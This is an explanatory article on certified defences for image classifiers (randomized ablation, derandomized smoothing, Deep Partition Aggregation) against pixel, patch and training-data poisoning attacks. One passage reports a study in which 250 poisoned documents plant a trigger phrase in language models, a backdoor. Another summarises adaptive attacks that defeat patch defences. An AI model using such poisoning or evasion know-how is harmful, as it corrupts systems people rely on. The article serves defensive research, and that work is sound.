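# Derandomized smoothing and randomized ablation: certified defences against patch and poisoning attacks

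## What does a certificate against patches or poisoned data guarantee?

Randomized ablation and derandomized smoothing are two methods for building image classifiers with provable guarantees. For a given image, the guarantee is a number of pixels, or a patch size, that an attacker must exceed to change the classifier's answer. Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced randomized ablation in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* to defend against attacks on a few scattered pixels. Their *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) adapted it to attacks that fill one patch of the image, and their *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) extended the idea to attacks on training data. All three methods run or train an ordinary model many times on small parts of the data and take a vote, so an attacker who controls only a few pixels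 or training samples can affect only a few votes.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the types of road sign. Its developers train it on labelled examples (the training set) and then test it on others (the test set). Most experiments in this field use three public image datasets: MNIST, which has handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels; CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes; and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier labels it differently, although a person would not. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes these attacks, which alter the inputs of a finished model, from poisoning attacks, which alter its training data.

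### Three kinds of attack

Every proof of robustness assumes a threat model, an exact statement of what an attacker may do. Three threat models matter here.

A sparse attack changes a limited number of pixels, anywhere in the image, by any amount. It is also called an L0 attack, because the L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels at which they differ. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that changing one well-chosen pixel altered the predicted label of 68.36% of the CIFAR-10 test images tried and 16.04% of the ImageNet test images.

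A patch attack can change the pixels inside one contiguous region, usually a square, in any way, and its physical counterpart is a sticker. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a standard network labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker on the table, the network labelled the new picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so it did not depend on the scene, and anyone could print a copy and use it. The sticker was easy to see, but they argued that nobody looks at most of the inputs a deployed model handles, and that a person who did notice the sticker might take it for art.

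A square patch of *m* × *m* pixels is a much more restricted special case of a sparse attack on *m*² pixels. A 5 × 5 patch can occupy 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to pick 25 scattered pixels. A guarantee against a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, removes or alters training samples or their labels but does not change the test input. The damage appears in the trained model's predictions.

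In each of these threat models, the size of an attack is a count (of pixels, of pixels along the side of a patch, or of training samples), and there is no limit on how far each item may change. This is because a sticker can have any colours, and someone who slips a document into a training set writes the whole document. Much other work on adversarial examples instead limits the total amount of change, often by the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 distance of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 80 levels in ten pixels, or 8 levels in a thousand. Such a limit suits faint noise spread over the whole picture, but it suits a sticker badly, because turning a 5 × 5 patch from black to white already takes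 a distance of at least 5. Conversely, a guarantee against eight changed pixels does not cover faint noise, which changes every pixel.

An experiment on language models suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each written to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

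A certificate can assume limits on both the number of changes and the size of each. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker corrupts, how much the features and label of each may change, and how much the test input may change. Ablation and partitioning are the simplest case, limiting the number of changes but not their size.

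### Surviving known attacks and having a proof

If we test a defence by attacking it, the result depends on how good the attack is. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS), which Naseer and colleagues published in 2019, is an example. Neighbouring pixels tend to differ sharply inside an adversarial patch, so LGS dims pixels where the values change steeply. Levine and Feizi considered it the best practical defence of its time against patches on ImageNet.

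Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, first repeated the usual test. Their attack used the network's gradients to find the changes to the patch that would hurt accuracy most, and applied them in small steps. Against a patch of 42 × 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, the network with LGS still classified 78% of images correctly. They then changed only the gradient calculation, adding the smoothing step so that the attack optimised the patch against the network and the defence together. Accuracy fell to 14%, although the patch was restricted to a corner of the image in both runs. A second defence, digital watermarking (DW), which looks for the region with unusually strong influence on the output and blanks it out, also lost accuracy when the attack took it into account.

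| Defence | Attack takes the defence into account | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| DW | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| DW | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones, and cites one study that circumvented 13 of them. The attack in *IAP* (2025) got past all six patch defences it was tested against, including DW. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks tailored to a defence can defeat many existing ones, though PAD stayed relatively robust. PAD may well be sound, but Naseer and colleagues had also reported that LGS withstood an attack designed for defences of its type.

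A certificate is a proved lower bound, for one test input, on the size of attack needed to change the prediction. It holds for every attack within the threat model, including those not yet invented.

Chiang and colleagues then built the first certified defence against patches, using interval bound propagation. For a given patch position, the method lets each pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps every other pixel at its actual value. It then uses simple arithmetic to compute, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no patch at that position can change the label. The verifier repeats this for every position and certifies the image only if all of them pass. The intervals between the bounds are usually much wider than the range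 of values a real patch could produce, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. This training lowers its accuracy, and the team judged the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

### Reading the numbers

Clean accuracy is accuracy without any attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate against attacks of a stated size. For a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, the best model that Chiang and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3%. Papers on patches usually report one certified accuracy for each of a few patch sizes. As is now common, *CertMask* (2025) uses square patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels on ImageNet, and 0.4% (2 × 2) and 2.4% (5 × 5) on CIFAR-10.

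Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst attack the threat model allows, because a stronger attack might exist. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because the classifier might withstand every allowed attack on an image even when the proof fails. Cohen and colleagues call such certification methods conservative because they may decline to certify an input whose prediction no allowed attack can change.

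Accuracy against the worst possible patch lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and these two bounds can be very far apart. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied a certified defence called PatchCleanser to a network that reads German road signs, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with masks, and its certificate requires the network to give the right label under all 666 combinations of masks. With an ordinarily trained network, clean accuracy was 96.1%, accuracy under attack 74.6% and certified accuracy 4.8%. The 74.6% probably overestimates worst-case accuracy, because the attack targeted the network without its defence. Certification failed so often because one mask could hide the digits of a speed limit, and a 30 sign without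 its digits looks like an 80 sign. Retraining the network on masked signs, with the same defence, raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and accuracy under attack to 85.7%, while clean accuracy fell to 93.7%.

Median certified robustness summarizes certified accuracy in a single number, which is useful when attack sizes span a long range, as with pixels and training samples. It is the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Levine and Feizi illustrate it with five images. The classifier gets two of them wrong, so these have no certified robustness, and the other three have certificates of 1, 2 and 3 pixels. At an attack size of 1 pixel, three of the five images are correct with a large enough certificate, so certified accuracy is 60%. At 2 pixels only two remain, or 40%, so the median is 1. Leaving out the misclassified images would raise the median to 2, but a classifier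 could then improve its score by getting its least robust images wrong.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same, whether or not it is correct. Rose and Oprea define robustness as an unchanged prediction for every permitted corruption of the data, without reference to the true label. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can therefore have a strong certificate, which guarantees that no small sticker will change the wrong prediction. Only certified accuracy also requires predictions to be correct, which researchers can check because they have the test set's labels.

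A user of a deployed classifier has no such labels and may not know whether someone has already tampered with the image, but the certificate is still useful. Suppose the image has a certificate against 5 × 5 patches and does contain one. The original image differs from it only inside that patch, so the certificate also covers the original, and the classifier would have given it the same label. The same reasoning applies to a training set that may already contain poison. In both cases the guarantee concerns one particular input. Some earlier work on poisoning instead guaranteed a level of average accuracy, assuming that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. Levine and Feizi point out that such a guarantee implies nothing about any specific test sample.

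### From added noise to ablation

Ablation grew out of randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. If the noise is much larger than the attack, noisy copies of the attacked image are nearly indistinguishable from noisy copies of the original. The attack can therefore change each label's share of the votes only by a bounded amount, and it can't change the result if the winning label leads by enough. The proof requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it works for large networks. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, where no other type of certified defence had been feasible, but only for attacks within an L2 distance of 0.5, equivalent to changing a single pixel by about half its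 brightness range. Levine and Feizi instead deleted most of the pixels in each copy. If an attacker alters only a few pixels, the network usually receives none of them, and it makes no difference how much they were altered.

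## What construction do these defences share?

Randomized ablation, derandomized smoothing and Deep Partition Aggregation all take a vote over small parts of the data, called views, and differ mainly in the views they use. In an image, a view might be 45 scattered pixels or a vertical band four pixels wide, with everything else hidden. In a training set, a view is a subset of the samples. An ordinary model, called the base classifier, produces one vote from each view. For training data, there is one base classifier per subset, and all of them label the same test image. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes.

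If a view contains nothing the attacker changed, its vote stays the same. To prove that a prediction is safe, we therefore only need to know how many views the attacker can affect and the winning class's lead in votes.

### The vote-counting argument

Suppose there are *N* views, and an attack of a given size can affect at most *A* of them, a share of *D* = *A*/*N*. On the given data, the winning class has *W* votes and the runner-up has *R*. If *W* − *R* is greater than 2*A*, no attack of that size can change the prediction. Equivalently, the prediction is safe if the gap in vote shares is greater than 2*D*.

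At least *N* − *A* views contain nothing the attacker changed, so their votes stay the same. At most *A* votes can change, so no class can gain or lose more than *A* votes. After the attack, the winner still has at least *W* − *A* votes, and every other class, having started with at most *R*, has at most *R* + *A*. The winner therefore stays in front if *W* − *A* > *R* + *A*, which is the same condition as *W* − *R* > 2*A*.

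Levine and Feizi proved this for randomly chosen pixels, where a class's share of the vote is the probability that the base classifier returns it on a random view. Their later proofs for patches and training data follow the same steps, with vote counts in place of probabilities.

The factor of two arises because an affected view can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap by two. If attackers could only remove votes, a gap above *A* would be enough. But they have full control over what they put into the view, and the proof assumes that any affected view can produce any vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) describe this worst case for training labels, assuming that one changed label is enough to change the vote of the base classifier trained on it.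 Real base classifiers are often harder to change, so the true robustness may exceed what the certificate guarantees.

Suppose ten views have no items in common, so each changed item affects one view. Seven views vote for class A, two for class B and one for class C. An attacker does best by converting A's votes into B's. One change makes the score 6 to 3, and a second makes it 5 to 4, so A still wins. A third can make it 4 to 5, which flips the prediction. The formula gives the same result. Certifying two changes requires a gap above 4, and certifying three requires a gap above 6. The initial gap is 5, so the certificate covers two changes.

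Views can also overlap, or lie so close together that one attack affects several. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, illustrate this with a classifier that receives an image as five strips, four of which yield the label "panda" and one "cat". A patch can overlap two strips, so certification requires a gap of more than 4 votes, but the gap here is only 3. A patch covering the two leftmost strips, which both yielded "panda", could in fact change the result to three votes to two for "cat".

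### Ties

The argument so far requires the winner to stay strictly ahead, but a fixed rule for ties can sometimes relax this requirement slightly. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tied vote to the class with the smaller number. If the winner has a smaller number than every class that could catch up with it, it still wins a tie, so a gap of exactly 2*A* is enough. Otherwise the gap must be at least 2*A* + 1.

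Suppose the ten votes in the small case had been 6, 2 and 2. Two changes could produce a 4 to 4 tie. If the winner is class 1, it keeps the prediction in a tie, so the certificate is two changes. If the winner is class 3, it loses the tie, so the certificate is one. For disjoint subsets of training data, the certificate is half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from the lead before halving. If several classes share second place, one that would win a tie counts as the runner-up. Levine and Feizi note that the tie rule can raise a certificate by up to one.

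The tie-breaking rule must be deterministic, because an attacker who forced a tie might win a random tie-break. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses a form of the test that works for any deterministic rule. A prediction survives *k* changes to the training data if the vote gap between the top two classes is at least 2*k* + 1.

### What the argument takes for granted

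The proof does not assume neural networks or images, and it does not require the data to be independent samples from a distribution. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit with a general theorem for any collection of objects that an attacker might alter. The paper applies the theorem to graphs, where a network classifies each node partly from the nodes it is linked to, so the data points depend on one another. The theorem also allows an object to appear in more than one view. If changing one object can affect up to *d* views, then *r* changes can affect at most *d* × *r* views, and this product replaces *A*.

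The theorem requires that altering one object never moves another object into a different view. Suppose someone deals a training set into ten subsets in turn, with the first sample going to the first subset, the second to the second, and so on. An attacker who inserts a single sample at the top of the list shifts every later sample by one place, and all ten subsets change. The subset a sample goes to must therefore depend on that sample alone, which Deep Partition Aggregation achieves with a hash function. Image views avoid this problem because pixel positions are fixed.

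The same view must also produce the same vote each time. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same pixels, but two training runs on the same samples can produce different networks if the random starting weights or the order of the samples differ. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples and fix the random seed before they train each base classifier.

Finally, everything the base classifiers receive apart from their views has to stay the same. This condition caused a problem when Ghitu and Wicker extended the method to language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an ensemble can vote on each token just as it votes on a label. But the tokens already written are part of the input for the next one. A certificate for the fifth token therefore assumes that the first four are unchanged, and it no longer holds if an attacker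 can alter the second. Ghitu and Wicker had to develop separate certificates for whole sequences.

### A stricter test

Some papers instead require the winner's share minus *D* to exceed one half, because a class that keeps more than half of the votes wins however the others divide the rest. Any prediction that passes this majority test also passes the gap test, because if the winner has more than ½ + *D*, all the other classes together have less than ½ − *D*. The tests are equivalent for two classes, but the majority test is stricter for more than two, since it counts all the votes the winner did not get as if they went to a single rival.

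In the small case above, class A has 70% of the vote. One change leaves it with at least 60%, but two could leave it with 50%, which is not a majority. The majority test therefore certifies one change, while the gap test certifies two.

The difference can be much larger when the base classifiers are weak. Levine and Feizi split the MNIST training set into 3,000 subsets of about 20 images each. The base classifiers were right only 49.5% of the time, but their errors were spread over nine wrong digits, and the vote was right on 93.4% of test images. The gap test gave a median certified robustness of 509 inserted or removed training images. The right digit got slightly less than half of the votes on average, so the majority test would probably have failed on much of the test set even with no attack.

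The majority test is useful when the vote shares are estimated from a random sample of views instead of counted exactly. With estimated shares, the gap test needs bounds on the share of every class at once, and the margins of error grow with the number of classes. The majority test needs only a lower bound on the winner's share. Levine and Feizi used it for randomized ablation, with a statistical procedure taken from Cohen and colleagues.

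### Choosing the views

The lemma doesn't specify how to choose the views, and that choice is most of the difficulty. A vote gap can't exceed 100%, so if an attack can affect half of the views or more, the test *W* − *R* > 2*A* fails even when the vote is unanimous. The views therefore have to be small, or shaped so that the attack misses most of them. They also have to contain enough information for the base classifier to recognise the right class, or the vote gap won't be large.

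Voting ensembles are an old statistical technique for improving accuracy, and in that use the views are large. Levine and Feizi mention a standard recommendation to train each member on half of the data. No prediction could then be certified against even one poisoned sample, because that sample would affect about half of the members.

In randomized ablation on MNIST, showing more pixels in each view makes the smoothed classifier more accurate but lets an attacker affect more of the views. With 5 of the 784 pixels in each view, an attacker who changes 8 pixels affects only about 5% of the views, but 5 pixels reveal so little that the classifier is right on just 32% of test images. With 100 pixels, its accuracy is nearly 99%, but the same 8 changes affect about two thirds of the views, so no image can be certified against them. The best size Levine and Feizi tried was around 45 pixels, with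 an accuracy of 96.7% and a median certified robustness of 8 pixels.

Sometimes no good compromise exists. Gosch and colleagues tried plain partitioning on Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset with few labels. Splitting the labels into 281 subsets left an average of four in each, fewer than the dataset's seven classes. Even with 80 subsets, clean accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single network trained on everything. Splitting the links between nodes worked no better. Beyond about 50 subsets, hardly any links remained in each, and the base classifiers were no more accurate than a network that ignores links. Such a network is already immune to attacks on links, so the vote added nothing. To address this, they had each base classifier's training procedure add its own predicted labels and links to the subset before the final training.

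If the shape of the attack is known, views can be chosen to reduce the vote gap needed for a certificate. Levine and Feizi give the example of an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch and views of four pixels. If the four pixels are chosen at random, 46% of views contain some part of the patch, and a certificate requires a vote gap above 92%. If they form a 2 × 2 block, the patch affects 25% of views, and a gap above 50% is enough. The block reduces the number of affected views because neighbouring pixels tend to fall inside or outside the patch together.

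The table compares the main choices of view, using settings from the experiments of Levine and Feizi.

| Method | What a view is | Views one attack can affect | Sampled or all evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation | Pixels chosen at random, such as 45 of 784 on MNIST | 8 changed pixels: about 38% | Sampled (10,000 per image) |
| Column smoothing | A band of adjacent columns, such as 4 of 32 on CIFAR-10 | One 5 × 5 patch: 8 of 32 (25%) | All 32 |
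| Block smoothing | A square block, such as 12 × 12 pixels on CIFAR-10 | One 5 × 5 patch: 256 of 1,024 (25%) | All 1,024 |
| Partitioning of training data | One of several disjoint subsets, such as 50 subsets of about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | One inserted or removed image: 1 of 50 (2%) | All 50 |

Altering a training image counts as removing one and inserting another, so it can affect two subsets. The column setting shows the base classifier 128 pixels and the block setting shows it 144, with most of the picture hidden in both cases. If the 128 pixels were scattered at random, about 97% of views would contain at least one pixel of the patch, too many for certification to work.

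### What "derandomized" means

There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from 784, so nobody can run the base classifier on all of them. Levine and Feizi drew 1,000 random views of each image to find the class likely to win the vote, and another 10,000 to calculate a lower bound on that class's share. The bound holds with 95% confidence, so a certificate based on it has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The classifier also has to abstain when the sample does not show clearly which class is ahead. A larger sample reduces both problems but cannot eliminate them.

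A 32-pixel-wide image has only 32 bands of a given width, counting those that run off one edge and continue at the other. Running the base classifier on all 32 gives the exact vote. The affected share is also exact, so the certificate has no failure probability. The method is called "derandomized" because it evaluates every view rather than a random sample. Each prediction also takes less computation, with 32 runs of the network instead of the 10,000 to 100,000 that randomized ablation needs.

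Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 5 × 5 patches, using bands four columns wide. It was 57.4% when they evaluated every band and 49.6% when they sampled bands at random. They attribute the improvement partly to eliminating estimation error, but that error was small. With 10,000 samples, the lower bound on the winner's share of the votes is at most about one percentage point below the true value, while each band's vote is worth about three. Most of the difference probably arises because the sampled version had to pass the majority test, whereas the exact version needed to pass only the gap test.

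Exact counting matters even more for training data, where every additional view means training another network. Deep Partition Aggregation avoids sampling by using disjoint subsets, which raises the required vote gap only slightly. Levine and Feizi consider a case with 60,000 training samples, 50 labels for each base classifier and an attacker who changes 200 labels. With independently drawn random subsets, the attacker would affect 15.4% of the base classifiers. With 1,200 disjoint subsets, the attacker would affect at most 16.7%, since in the worst case every changed label falls in a different subset, whereas random subsets sometimes contain two or more of them. The required vote gap rises from about 31% to 33%, but 1,200 networks are enough for an exact result.

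Even against attacks on scattered pixels, a defender can certify predictions without random sampling. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the pixels, rather than the training images, into disjoint sets and train a separate network on each set. A changed pixel can then affect only one vote, wherever it lies, and the certificate is deterministic. On CIFAR-10 their median certificate was 13 pixels, against 10 for an improved version of randomized ablation, and certification was up to 3,000 times faster across their experiments. Because each network uses the same pixel positions in training and prediction, the certificate still holds if the attacker also changes the same pixels in every training image.

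## How does randomized ablation certify against a few changed pixels?

A sparse attack can change pixels anywhere in the image, so the defender can't design the views around a patch shape. In randomized ablation, Levine and Feizi therefore choose the visible pixels at random. They keep *k* of the image's *d* pixels, with every set of *k* positions equally likely, and replace the rest with a NULL symbol that stands for missing information. The base classifier labels thousands of these views, each with new random positions, and each label counts as one vote.

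Suppose an image has five pixels, with values 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Keeping positions 2, 4 and 5 gives the view NULL, 1, NULL, 0, 1. The view is the same size as the image, so the network receives each visible pixel in its original position.

Randomized ablation chooses which pixels to keep at random, regardless of what the image contains. If it favoured bright pixels, for example, an attacker could make the changed pixels bright so that they appeared in more views, and the count of affected views would no longer be valid.

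The base classifier is an ordinary convolutional network trained on ablated images that keep the same number of pixels as the ones it will label. A network trained only on complete images would probably do badly on an MNIST image with only 45 pixels kept, which is 94% blank. The certificate is valid however the network is trained, but good training makes the votes more accurate and closer to unanimous.

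### Marking a pixel as hidden

A network takes numbers as input, so NULL needs a numerical code. Zero is a poor choice because it already represents black in greyscale images, and most of an MNIST image is black. Levine and Feizi instead encode each greyscale pixel as two numbers, its brightness *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the inverse, 1 − *s*. White becomes (1, 0), black (0, 1) and mid-grey (0.5, 0.5), while NULL is (0, 0). The two numbers add up to 1 for every visible pixel and to 0 for every hidden one. A colour pixel gets six numbers, which are its red, green and blue values and their inverses. Levine and Feizi also wanted NULL to be equally far from every colour, so that the network would not treat it as a shade of one of them.

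The proof does not need this code. Even if the hidden pixels all appeared as black, a view would contain no information about their true values, so an attacker would gain nothing by changing them. Only accuracy would suffer, and possibly not by much. Levine and Feizi also tried filling the hidden positions with the average pixel value of the training set. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median certified robustness fell from 8 pixels to 7. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.7% and the median stayed at 7. They explain that the average, a dark grey on MNIST, is not a common value in the images, so the network could still work out which pixels were missing.

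### Counting the affected views

The vote-counting argument depends on *D*, the share of views that contain at least one changed pixel. A pixel counts as one change, however many of its colour channels the attacker alters.

In the five-pixel image there are ten ways to choose three positions. If the attacker changes one pixel, four of the ten views leave it out and six contain it, so *D* is 60%. In general there are C(*d*, *k*) views, where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *d*. A view that misses all *r* changed pixels must draw its *k* positions from the remaining *d* − *r*, and there are C(*d* − *r*, *k*) ways to do that. Therefore

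*D* = 1 − C(*d* − *r*, *k*) / C(*d*, *k*).

The fraction is easier to calculate as a product. With *d* = 784 and *k* = 45, each view hides 739 pixels, so it hides the first changed pixel with probability 739/784. If the first is hidden, the second is hidden with probability 738/783. If both are hidden, the third is hidden with probability 737/782, and so on. For eight changed pixels, the product is 0.622. This is the probability that a view hides all eight, so *D*, the fraction of views an attacker can affect by changing them, is 0.378.

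Under the majority test, which Levine and Feizi use here, a certificate for eight pixels therefore requires more than 87.8% of the vote, or one half plus *D*. The threshold is 55.7% for one pixel, 71.1% for four and 91.4% for nine. Each further changed pixel raises it by less, because the attacker could already affect some of the views that contain that pixel. The first pixel adds 5.7 percentage points to *D*, and the ninth adds 3.6.

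When *r* is small compared with *d*, the formula is close to 1 − (1 − *k*/*d*)^*r*. For a given *r*, the result then depends almost entirely on *k*/*d*, the fraction of the image that a view shows. This favours high-resolution images, in which a small fraction of the pixels can still show what the picture contains. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used views of 1,000 pixels, which is 2% of a 224 × 224 image, and an attacker who changes 16 pixels affects 27.5% of these views.

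### Estimating the vote from a sample

The winner's share must be estimated from a sample of views. Levine and Feizi use a two-stage procedure from Cohen and colleagues. They pick the likely winner from 1,000 views, then use 10,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on its share at 95% confidence, with a standard formula for repeated yes-or-no trials. The certificate is the largest *r* for which this bound exceeds one half plus *D*. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

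The sample used to choose the class must be separate from the sample used to estimate its share of the vote. A class may lead in a sample partly by luck, so an estimate from the same views would tend to be too high. Choosing the wrong class in the first stage does not weaken the guarantee. In the second sample, that class would probably get less than half of the vote, and the procedure would then abstain.

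On MNIST, sampling reduces certified robustness very little. To certify eight pixels, the winning class's true share of the votes must exceed 87.8%. In a sample of 10,000 votes, it needs about 8,840, or 88.4%, to allow for sampling error. Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications with 100,000 views in the second stage and 99.9% confidence, and the median certified robustness did not change.

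Sampling matters more when a certificate needs a nearly unanimous vote. Even if all 10,000 sampled views agree, the lower bound on the vote share is only 99.97%, because the sample might have missed a few dissenting views. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, where they certified detectors of harmful requests by masking each token of the request with a probability of 10%. In their setting, certifying against one changed token requires an average detector score just above 90%, while two tokens require 99% and three require 99.9%. They calculated that cutting the sample from 1,000,000 to 10,000 views would reduce the average certificate from 1.64 tokens to 1.39.

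The 95% confidence applies to each image separately. Raising it without losing robustness takes more views and therefore more computing time. Hammoudeh and Lowd later certified images using 100,000 views each on a desktop graphics card, which took 0.7 seconds per MNIST image and 5.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

A user who wants a label but no certificate can use a simpler test. The classifier compares the counts of the two most frequent labels and abstains if a gap that large could plausibly arise by chance between two equally popular labels. With 10,000 views divided between two labels, the leader needs to be about 200 votes ahead. On MNIST, with 45 visible pixels, the classifier abstained on only 0.45% of test images.

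An attacker can still exploit this test. The certificate concerns the vote over all possible views, but a deployed classifier only has a sample of them. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attack just inside the certified size might leave the winner barely ahead, so the classifier abstains most of the time. This doesn't produce a wrong label, but for some applications an abstention is bad enough. A defender could prevent it by certifying only images on which the winner would stay ahead by some margin under attack.

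### How many pixels should a view show?

The number of visible pixels, *k*, is the main setting of the method. The table gives MNIST results for several values of *k*. The third column, calculated from the formula for *D*, gives the share of the vote needed to certify a prediction against eight changed pixels.

| Visible pixels | Accuracy | Vote needed to certify 8 pixels | Median certified robustness |
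|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | 55.0% | None |
| 10 | 74.9% | 59.8% | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 68.8% | 3 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 76.9% | 7 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 87.8% | 8 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 7 |
| 80 | 98.4% | Impossible | 5 |
| 100 | 98.8% | Impossible | 4 |

The median rises to 8 and then falls, although accuracy keeps improving. When views are very small, the network's labels are often unreliable, and a few more pixels help a great deal. Going from 10 visible pixels to 30 raises the required share of votes by 17 points, but the share for the right digit rises by more than that. By 45 pixels the network already labels most views correctly, so it cannot improve enough to offset the further 9.5-point rise in the requirement between 45 and 60. From 65 visible pixels on, eight changed pixels affect more than half of the views, which rules out a certificate against that many changes.

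In the row for 10 visible pixels, the classifier is right on three quarters of the images, but its median certificate is zero. To certify one changed pixel at this setting, the correct digit needs 51.3% of the vote. On many images it must have won with less than that, which is enough for a correct classification but not for a certificate.

Keeping 40 pixels visible gave the same median certificate of 8 pixels as keeping 45, but with a lower accuracy of 96.3%, so Levine and Feizi preferred 45. A similar unprotected network reaches about 99% accuracy.

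### Results on colour photographs

The best settings for the three datasets were as follows. The last column again comes from the formula.

| Dataset | Visible pixels | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, smoothed | Median certified robustness | Vote needed for that certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 | 91.4% |
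| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 | 77.5% |

On CIFAR-10 the median certificate is nearly as high as on MNIST, but accuracy drops by 15 points instead of two or three. Levine and Feizi suggest that CIFAR-10 images are visually complex for their low resolution, so each pixel matters more to the label. Showing more pixels raises accuracy. With 150 visible pixels, accuracy was 85.2% and the median certificate was 4.

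Part of the trouble on CIFAR-10 was overfitting. With 75 visible pixels, the network correctly labelled 99.3% of views of training images but only 74.1% of views of test images. This surprised Levine and Feizi, because the network never received a complete training image and probably never received the same view twice. A larger network reached 75.2% on test images but was too slow to run on 10,000 views of every image. The CIFAR-10 results therefore depend on the networks and training of 2019 as well as the method, and a base classifier that generalised better from the same 75 pixels would get larger certificates from the same formula.

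The ImageNet median of 16 pixels covers all images, including those the classifier got wrong. The classifier was right on only 61% of images, so about four fifths of the correctly labelled images must have a certificate of at least 16 pixels for the median to reach 16. Among the correctly labelled images alone, the median was 33. With 500 visible pixels, that median rose to 63, but accuracy was only 52.8% and the overall median dropped to 0. With 2,000 visible pixels, the overall median was 11. Levine and Feizi tested 400 images, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Where the curve of certified accuracy lies so close to 50%, an error of that size could change the median considerably.

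### Hiding pixels or replacing them with noise

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) had proposed another defence against sparse attacks. It too keeps each pixel value with a fixed probability, but it replaces the rest with other random values, so the network's input does not reveal for certain which values are original.

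Lee and colleagues compared random replacement with the Gaussian noise of Cohen and colleagues. A guarantee in L2 distance implies one for a number of pixels, since changing *r* pixels by their full range produces an L2 distance of √*r*. On MNIST images reduced to black and white, Gaussian noise certified 46.4% of images against three changed pixels, so the median image was certified against two. Random replacement certified 52.4% against four pixels and 35.7% against five, for a median of 4. On ImageNet, random replacement certified 53.8% of images against one change and 39.4% against two, for a median of 1. Lee and colleagues counted each pixel's three colour channels separately, so one change on ImageNet affects only one channel of one pixel. Randomized ablation reached medians of 8 pixels on ordinary greyscale MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, where the attacker could change all channels of each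 pixel.

The proof is also much simpler for ablation because it only requires counting the affected views. With random replacement, the original and attacked images can produce the same noisy image with different probabilities, so the proof has to group all possible noisy images by the ratio of those probabilities. For ImageNet-sized images, Lee and colleagues needed about four days of computing for each noise level and number of changes, although the results then apply to every image and network.

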